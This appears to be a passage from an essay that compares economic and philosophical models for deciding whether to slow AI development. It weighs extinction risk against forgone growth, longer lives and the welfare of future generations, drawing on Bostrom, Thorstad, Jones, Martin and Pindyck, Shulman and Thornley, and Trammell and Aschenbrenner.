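Cowen and Bostrom both give future people full moral weight, but Cowen recommends growth and Bostrom recommends safety. Part of the reason is that Cowen considers a shorter future, of perhaps 10,000 years. Even over that period, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.02 percentage points, or about 0.01 points if life becomes only twice as good as it is now. Growth can rival safety over long periods only if the value of each year keeps compounding.

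If value grew by 1% a year until humanity's end, most of it would come in the last few centuries. A one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total whether humanity lasted a thousand years or a billion. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* identifies this as the case in which advancing progress can compete with reducing risk, but Ord thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run. At 1% a year, value would multiply a billionfold in about 2,100 years. Even a civilization spread across every galaxy it could reach would struggle to sustain that rate for a million years.

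Even if consumption grows without limit, a tiny reduction in risk can justify a one-year delay. With log utility, steady growth in consumption raises utility only linearly. Over a billion years, the break-even risk reduction is then about two parts in a billion, only twice the figure for a future that never improves after settlement.

### If the danger never goes away

Bostrom treats survival as something humanity has to achieve once. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) asks what happens if the risk of extinction recurs every century. He starts with a simple model from Ord, in which each century of human existence has value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if r is 20% and nearly a thousand centuries if r is 0.1%.

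Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. Cutting the risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, so it is worth f × v. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century of human existence, whatever r is.

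We can apply this to a delay by replacing Bostrom's billion years with the expected length of a future under continuing risk, which is 1/r centuries. The next table shows the results, assuming life after the transition is so good that the years of waiting have almost no value by comparison.

| Risk per century after the transition | Expected length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Break-even for a one-year delay |
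|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years | One in a million |
| One in ten million | 1 billion years | 10 million years | One in a billion |

Continuing risk of 20% a century raises the break-even reduction two-million-fold. Bostrom's ratio needs later risk to be almost zero.

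Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, even if humanity never left Earth. That reduction is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher.

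The same paper shows why removing one danger may accomplish less than it seems to. Two researchers had estimated that a $250 billion program to reduce biological extinction risks by 1% could save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5, on their most favorable assumptions. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because something else would probably kill many of the people the program saved. Safer AI would likewise be worth less if other dangers remained.

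Growth in value makes cutting risk only somewhat more valuable. With a risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value if value grows linearly, and four and a half centuries if it grows with the square of time. A "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety, adds the most. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century.

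*High risk, low reward* gives reasons to doubt such a drop in risk. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that uniting the large countries would multiply the number of people each government acts for by at most about twenty, which could make governments care more about the risk but would not reduce it nearly enough.

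Space settlement is a better reason to expect the risk to fall. A disaster on one planet wouldn't kill people around a thousand other stars, although a war or a hostile AI might spread between them. AI could also end the time of perils if a well-designed system protected humanity from other dangers. Thorstad sets that possibility aside because it would take too long to assess.

If AI would protect people from other dangers, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of 1% a century, each year of delay adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which is 100,000 times the loss from Bostrom's astronomical waste over the same year. To be worthwhile, a frontier slowdown would then have to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.01 percentage points for each year of delay, even with a billion years at stake.

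### Small chances of an enormous future

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years after the transition and a 99% chance of lasting 500. The expected length is about ten million years, so the break-even reduction for a one-year delay is one in ten million. Even if the chance of a billion years were one in a million, that possibility would account for two-thirds of the expected length. Uncertainty is therefore a strong reply to Thorstad for anyone who maximizes expected value.

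Critics consider this fanatical. Thorstad cites the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, who think people shouldn't let tiny probabilities of vast gains dominate their decisions. If we ignore probabilities below some threshold, the billion-year future may drop out of the calculation, leaving only the 500 years.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also has problems. If people ignored anything less likely than one in a million, they would reject a safety measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in two million. They would reject ten thousand such measures one by one, even though together the measures would lower it by half a percentage point.

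*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a compromise that requires people to choose one option over another when it is at least as likely to reach every possible level of total value and more likely to reach some level. Total value in the universe is already very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how big the universe is. On the prior the paper considers, a universe at least a thousand times larger is only a hundred times less likely. With that much background uncertainty, the rule usually recommends the option with the higher expected value, except when its advantage depends on extremely small probabilities.

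This casts doubt on the claim that reducing risk by one part in a billion is enough to justify a year's delay. It does less to weaken the case for a delay that would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, as long as a long future is reasonably likely.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, even if humanity later makes up for the delay in every other way. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year so far away that even a ship traveling at the speed of light could never reach them.

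About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and each year the expansion of the universe removes only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. If civilization would last a billion years, this loss raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay from 1 to 1.2 parts in a billion. The loss matters more if civilization could last a trillion years, as Ord thinks possible around other stars. Dividing the delay by that lifespan (D/T) would then imply that reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a ten-billion-year delay, but by that time about 80% of the reachable galaxies would be out of reach. Humanity would lose 1% of them after about 50 million years, so the longest delay worth accepting for a one-point reduction is closer to 50 million years.

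### People who would never exist

All these calculations count the prevention of future lives as a loss. On a person-affecting view, additional people are not a benefit, so neither the trillions of lives lost each second nor the far larger number lost to extinction would count. Bostrom estimates that, on this view, if nobody alive today will survive to enjoy space settlement, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person. He calls preventing it very important, but not enough to override every other cause.

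With 40 years at stake, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about five months of delay if life before advanced AI has no value compared with life after it, and about ten months if it is half as good. Both delays are under a year, far shorter than the earlier figure of ten million years.

Speed becomes more important if some living people could survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, since technology might halt aging. More money does little for someone who is already rich, but he saw no clear reason why a longer life or greater mental powers would lose value as quickly. People who die of old age during a delay would miss these benefits, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh their deaths against the risk of extinction. Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this case for speed.

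Defenders of the growth argument can't escape Bostrom's conclusion simply by adopting the person-affecting view. Bostrom notes that almost any policy with large effects changes who is born, because it changes which people meet and when they conceive children. On his strict version of the view, a slowdown therefore harms almost nobody in later generations, since the richer people who would have existed without it are different people. This excludes the compounding losses from slower growth as well as the loss of future generations to extinction, leaving only the effects on people alive today.

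A looser version could compare the welfare of later generations, whoever belongs to them, without counting their never existing as a loss. A year's delay would then harm people centuries from now, but extinction would not. Thorstad thinks the view that creating happy people is neutral may hold up even when the number of possible people is astronomical. Its defenders still have to explain why it would be wrong to create someone who would only suffer, if creating someone with a wonderful life is neutral.

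## Longer lives as a benefit that does not diminish

Longer lives can justify much larger risks than extra consumption can. With a γ of 2, the planner in Jones's second model would accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. If the AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, Jones finds that the maximum acceptable risk rises to 29%. With a γ of 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

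He reasons that an AI able to speed up growth that much might also cure cancer and heart disease. At a constant death rate of 1% a year, life expectancy is 100 years, so halving the rate doubles life expectancy to 200. He uses the halving as an example and doesn't forecast it.

### Years of life against years of life

Extinction and medicine can both be measured in years of life lost or gained, so they can be compared directly. Extra consumption first has to be converted into utility, and it adds less utility as people get richer. A person's annual risk of dying is the sum of the risk from ordinary causes and the risk from extinction, so an AI that raises the annual extinction risk by half a percentage point and lowers the death rate from ordinary causes by the same amount leaves each person's chance of survival unchanged.

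In the second model, the lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. If consumption never changed and each year of life had the same utility u, this would raise total utility from u/0.02 to u/0.015, a gain of one third. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, so the cutoff would be 25% for every γ. The next table separates this effect from the effect of growth.

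| What AI changes | Cutoff if γ is 1 | Cutoff if γ is 2 | Cutoff if γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Death rate halves, growth stays at 2% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Both | 59% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones published the top and bottom rows for a γ of 2 and 3. The other figures come from his formula. With log utility, growth contributes more than health. With a γ of 2, longer lives alone give a cutoff of 26%, and fast growth adds only three percentage points. So someone who accepts a γ of 2 or more and still wants to take a large risk for AI is mostly making a claim about medicine, even if they quote GDP forecasts.

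That claim needs its own evidence. If γ is 2 and AI lowers the death rate by a tenth, the cutoff is 9.7%, about twice the 4.3% for growth alone. If AI halves the death rate, but only after twenty years of trials and slow adoption, the cutoff is 23%. But if narrow AI and ordinary research would halve it just as soon, frontier AI would add only consumption, and the cutoff would be 4.3%.

Delaying medicine also does a different kind of harm from delaying growth. The loss falls on people alive during the delay, some of whom die when the new treatments would have saved them. It doesn't compound, because people born after the treatments arrive get the full benefit either way. The growth argument is based on the interests of distant generations, but with a γ of 2 or more, most of the case for speed comes from the benefit to people who might otherwise die before the treatments arrive.

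### Why one cutoff exceeds 90%

Jones also considers a planner who gives more weight to the future, setting pure time preference minus the birth rate to −0.45% instead of 1%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. If AI also brings infinite consumption, the cutoff for existential risk is about 91%, whether γ is 2 or 3. The lower discount rate makes total utility roughly eleven times as high, so the planner would accept AI even with a one-in-ten chance of survival.

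Much of that utility belongs to additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After a thousand years, the population would be 148 times as large as at the old death rate.

Jones also tries assuming that the same number of babies are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50%. He concludes that the constant birth rate is not important. That is true for his claim that a patient planner might accept a very large risk, but a constant birth rate lowers the required chance of survival from 50% to 9%.

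The 29% cutoff doesn't depend on counting additional people. Someone alive today who has a pure time preference of 1% and ignores births would use the same effective rates of 2% and 1.5% and reach the same cutoff.

### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the working paper whose abstract Cowen posted, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In 2003, he counted everyone who might ever live and put safety first. He now compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, since 170,000 people already die every day.

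His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that AI-designed medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that the AI kills everyone. The threshold is 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would still be 33%.

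The highest acceptable risk is much lower, at 44%, for people who discount their own future at 3% a year. To them, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk declines at a continuous rate s. Someone who waits another year has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Without discounting, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

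p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is today's annual risk of death (2.5%) and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (0.07%). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when it reaches 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, they should hold out for 3.4%. If it removes only 1%, they should launch at 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

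The table below shows how the advice changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays are his figures, and the last three thresholds follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year |
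|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The last row applies diminishing value to lifetimes rather than to consumption. Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 for years of life from studies in health economics, which means that doubling someone's discounted lifetime makes it 67% more valuable. The benefit of longer lives therefore does diminish, but far more slowly than the benefit of consumption when γ is 2. Even this more cautious planner accepts a risk of about 21% at launch in the fourth column.

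The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which averages hide. Under the first version of the rule, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

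### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they reduce the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years remove almost half the risk, and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If the system existed today with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause before deployment would be 1.3 years. If the risk were 5%, the best pause would be under four months.

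Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose advanced AI is ten years away, the risk would be 20% if it launched today, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. If developers could build it immediately, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch nine years earlier than on the ordinary schedule, at a risk of about 10.5% instead of 8.3%. The extra two points are worth accepting in his model because an average person has a 20% chance of dying in those nine years.

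A frontier slowdown would delay development, the stage that Bostrom wants to speed up. Amodei, however, wants an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. Bostrom's preference depends on safety research advancing quickly once the system exists. He gives plausible reasons to expect this, but he assumes the size of the gain. Developers would also have to keep a dangerous and very valuable system undeployed while they studied it.

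Tests could improve on a pause of fixed length, because people could launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Bostrom models tests that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. In a scenario where the system is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In other scenarios, testing shortens the pause.

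He doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy. A pause might move the work to less careful developers or secret military programs, or it might become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also sees a possible role for a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs if the two countries are about equally advanced.

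### What living people care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and treats living people as if they cared almost entirely about wellbeing. Häggström cares about people who aren't born yet, and Bostrom's model gives that preference no weight. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

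The paper considers people's love for their relatives. Grandparents may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry it for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. This can only be true of relatives who are already alive. Unborn great-grandchildren would not benefit from a hurried launch as a dying parent might, and extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

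Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one critic wrote that living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Häggström calls the paper's explicit limit on its scope a "deniability clause", since Bostrom can disown the conclusion while policymakers act on it. The title says that the paper is about existing people, but the comparison with surgery, which risks only the patient's life, invites a broader reading.

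A commenter who sympathized with Bostrom questioned how much people care about the distant future. People are having fewer children, and a survey found that participants didn't judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when researchers asked in the simplest way. This is reasonable evidence that most people aren't longtermists, but the result can change even if they aren't. If someone cares as much about humanity surviving as about all of their own remaining life without AI, the highest acceptable risk falls from 44% to 28%, assuming 3% discounting and no improvement in the quality of life. If they care ten times as much about humanity surviving, it falls to 7%.

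Other critics complained that Bostrom assumes the medical gains. He models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He accepts that an effective treatment for aging would make waiting much less harmful. In the scenario where the system already exists, lowering the death rate to 0.07% before launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, but leaves it at 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%.

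Superintelligence might also fail to cure aging, or take so long that many living people never benefit. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing lives of 1,400 years and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk is still 77%, because even a small chance of so many extra years greatly raises the expected lifespan. Discounting at 3% lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

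## Willingness to pay to avert catastrophes

Economists define a society's willingness to pay to remove a danger as the largest share of consumption it would give up, now and in every later year. Forgone growth counts as payment even though it doesn't pass through a government budget. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay lowers later consumption by 7.7%, so it is worthwhile if people would give up more than that for the safety it brings.

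### Why large projects interfere with one another

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, asked which disasters a society should prevent when it faces several that are each expensive to avert. In one example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. γ is 2, and preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption, now and later. People would pay up to 40% to prevent just one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But total utility is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one, and −4.73 if they prevent both. Paying for one project makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more than the second project helps.

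Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. People would pay 33% to prevent a disaster if it were the only one, but they pay 40% when there is a second, because the second might leave them poor, and each unit of consumption matters more when they are poor.

In the full model, consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe arrives at random at a known average rate, permanently destroys a random share of consumption, and can happen again. If people would pay a share w to eliminate one type and doing so costs a share τ, the benefit and cost in terms of utility are

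B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

The best combination of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of every B) / (the product of every 1 + K).

Benefits therefore add up while costs multiply. Choosing the best project, then the next best, and so on can give the wrong answer. In one example with three catastrophes, the project that is best on its own isn't part of the best combination.

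Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, using numbers they describe as rough.

| Danger | Cost of removing it | Willingness to pay if γ is 2 | Remove it? | Willingness to pay if γ is 4 | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
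| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Each project is worth more than it costs, but society should not carry out all seven at any of these values of γ. If γ is 4, the amounts people would pay to avert each catastrophe separately add up to 91% of consumption, but they would pay only 44% to avert all of them together.

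AI isn't on the list, but we can add a one-year delay that costs 7.7% of consumption. If γ is 2 and society is already paying for the five projects marked "yes", the delay is worth adding only if people would pay about 11% of consumption for the safety it brings. An analyst who considered the delay on its own would set this threshold too low, at 7.7%.

There are two exceptions. Society can judge each project separately if utility is logarithmic, or if both the damage and the cost slow consumption growth rather than lower the level of consumption. A delay lowers the level, so the second exception doesn't apply.

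### Counting deaths as well as lost consumption

The 1918 flu killed 4% to 5% of the population of Europe and the United States but barely affected the survivors' consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) therefore also considers a type of catastrophe that kills a random share of people and leaves everyone else's consumption unchanged. It uses the value of a statistical life to convert the deaths into an equally bad loss of consumption. With cautious assumptions about how often pandemics strike, it finds that society would give up more than 10% of its consumption to eliminate them. A good part of that willingness to pay comes from the background risk of economic disasters.

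According to the 2015 paper, if a life is worth six times lifetime consumption, a 1% risk of death is at least as bad as a 5% fall in consumption. At that rate, losing 7.7% of consumption is no worse than a 1.5% risk of death.

The VSL is reliable only for small risks, but Martin and Pindyck point out that each person's chance of dying is small even in a severe pandemic.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

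Willingness to pay can become unlimited if extreme disasters aren't rare enough. Suppose γ is 2, so that utility is −1/c, and today's consumption is 1. Consumption might fall to 1/2 with probability 1/2, to 1/4 with probability 1/4, to 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, so each possibility adds −1 to expected utility, and the total is minus infinity. Economists call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If each further halving were a third as likely as the one before, the total would be finite.

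Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people who estimate how a complex system behaves from limited data can't rule out that it is far more dangerous than their best guess, so the distribution of possible losses has a fat tail. Learning more doesn't fully solve this. Under his dismal theorem, the expected loss from such a system can be infinite, and the small chance of ruin can matter more than the discount rate. People know even less about superintelligence than about the climate, so his argument seems to favor paying almost any price to avoid it.

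In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that many kinds of uncertainty don't lead to an infinite loss. Martin and Pindyck rule out very fat tails by assumption. Without that restriction, their figures for a climate catastrophe would give an infinite loss at a γ of 5.

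The infinite loss also depends on utility having no lower limit. If death has a utility of zero and nothing is worse, as in Jones's models, extinction destroys a large but finite amount of utility, and people would pay only a finite amount to avoid a small chance of it. Even without a lower limit, the theorem wouldn't help us decide whether to delay AI. A world that delays AI could still be ruined by a war or an engineered virus, so both choices might have an expected utility of minus infinity, and we couldn't rank them.

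### Jones on how much to spend

In his March 2025 paper, Jones starts with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison is loose, because many people died despite the cutbacks, and the 4% paid only for whatever further deaths the cutbacks prevented. Jones also notes that the pandemic was short and that few people think the 4% was the right amount.

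His calculation with the VSL is more useful. In it, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year when spread over two decades. People should pay at most this much to remove the whole risk, and less to remove only part of it.

To find out how much less, Jones models a planner who spends a share x of GDP every year for a set period, after which humanity either dies out or survives. The risk of extinction is

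(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The period lasts ten years and γ is 2. He finds that the planner should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he changes one assumption at a time, the answer ranges from 5.9% to 29.5%.

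Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations with these ranges:

- a risk of 0 to 2%
- a removable share of 0 to 100%
- a fraction of the removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP of 0 to 99%
- a VSL of $5 million to $15 million
- a period of 5 to 20 years

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These figures don't count future generations. Counting one future generation raises the share of runs in which the best level is at least 1% to 84%.

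However, these results conflict with the $10 million value of life he uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at that value. The conflict arises because his equations include the benefits of ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If they included all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero.

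Jones gives spending figures of 15.8% and 8.3% of GDP for extinction risks of 1% and 0.5%, but on the corrected calculation they apply to risks of 10% and 5%. These higher risks match the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, so someone who accepts those estimates still has good reason to spend much more than 1% of GDP. But after the correction, any spending is worthwhile in well under half of his main Monte Carlo runs, so they no longer support the claim that it is worthwhile in most cases.

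### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by applying the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use. Their proposed ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

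That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. With a low VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions, and about 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to use the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than 20 times the cost. The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction in risk, which is their own judgement.

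They also want governments to count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors. Voters would then decide how much weight future people get.

Shulman and Thornley's package includes very little for AI, at most $10 billion over the decade for safety and governance, or about $30 per American. They list slowing down dangerous technologies, including those with only very small risks, among the measures governments could adopt only "at extreme cost to those alive today". They think voters would reject a program of such measures. But they don't calculate the cost of slowing AI, so they haven't shown that a short delay would fail their test.

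### A year's delay as a payment

We can compare a delay with these sums by calculating how much an average American would pay today to avoid the delay. We assume that this person has forty years to live, consumes $56,000 a year and doesn't discount the future, and that AI raises growth from 2% to the rate shown in the table. We convert the lost consumption into utility and then into today's dollars.

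| | 10% growth with AI | 3.5% growth with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a one-year delay if γ is 1 | $177,000 | $33,000 |
| Cost of a one-year delay if γ is 2 | $44,000 | $18,000 |

If a one-year delay lowered living people's risk of death by one percentage point, it would be worth $100,000 per person at Jones's VSL. That covers the cost in every case except log utility with 10% growth. If people discount their own future at 3%, the cost in that case falls to about $102,000, and the delay roughly breaks even. A delay that lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point would be worth $10,000, which is less than any of the costs in the table.

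Even if Jones were right that spending 1% of GDP is usually worthwhile, this wouldn't show that people should accept a delay. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, less than half the cost of the cheapest delay in the table.

### Buying safety with money or with time

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend to make it safer. But his formula also implies a value for extra time, since another year of spending lowers the risk further. If the initial risk is 1% and society spends 1% of GDP a year, an eleventh year of spending lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, which is worth roughly $320 per person. If the initial risk is 10%, the eleventh year is worth $3,200 per person. Both amounts are far below the cost of a year's delay, so someone who accepts his formula could support a large safety budget and still oppose slowing AI.

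A delay may also achieve less once the safety budget is in place. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. If a delay and a research program guard against the same AI failures, paying for the research makes the delay less valuable.

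The opposite could be true if research takes time that money can't shorten. Jones's formula treats 2% of GDP for five years as equivalent to 1% for ten, which leaves out the main reason Amodei gives for slowing down. A laboratory can hire twice as many researchers, but they may still have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. A bigger budget would then achieve little without a delay, though research would still need funding so that enough people could use the extra time.

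## Whether slower growth lowers the risk

Slowing AI to reduce risk works only if waiting is reasonably safe. Jones's second model assumes that a planner who never adopts AI faces no risk of extinction. But nuclear weapons already exist, and biologists can already alter viruses. If humanity runs some risk every year, a slowdown could leave people exposed for longer by delaying the inventions or wealth that would protect them.

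Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

### Time spent at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in an earlier version of the paper. In their simplest model, the hazard δ is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, and it depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and humanity survives with probability e^(−X). Because technology passes through every level once on its way up, we can also add up the risk level by level:

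X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. Dividing by the speed gives the time spent at each level, so doubling the speed halves X.

Suppose technology must pass through three more stages before it makes the world safe. At today's speed each stage takes fifty years, and the annual hazards of catastrophe are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25, which gives a 22% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed halves the time spent in each stage, so the cumulative hazard falls to 0.125 and the chance to 12%. At half speed, the chance is 39%. If progress stops permanently in the first stage, the 0.1% annual hazard never ends, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% within a thousand years and approaches certainty after that.

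The faster society is in more danger at first. After fifty years it has gone through the worst stage and run a total risk of 9.5%, compared with 4.9% at today's speed. The totals are equal after 75 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years therefore has a reason to want slower progress, while someone who cares about the whole future wants it faster.

All this depends on eventually reaching safety. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that acceleration can't make it more likely. Acceleration could still bring the catastrophe sooner, which matters to anyone who values the years before it.

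### Why the risk might rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect safety is that richer people buy more of it. In their second model, technology determines how much people could consume, and a planner lets them consume a share x of that and gives up the rest to reduce the danger. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how quickly technology becomes more dangerous, and β measures how well sacrifices work.

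While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have a better future to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found one in pollution as countries develop.

Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. Each doubling of consumption then halves the hazard if γ is 2, and reduces it by 29% if γ is 1.5. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time in years. The hazard summed over all future years is then infinite, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard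 settles at a constant level above zero.

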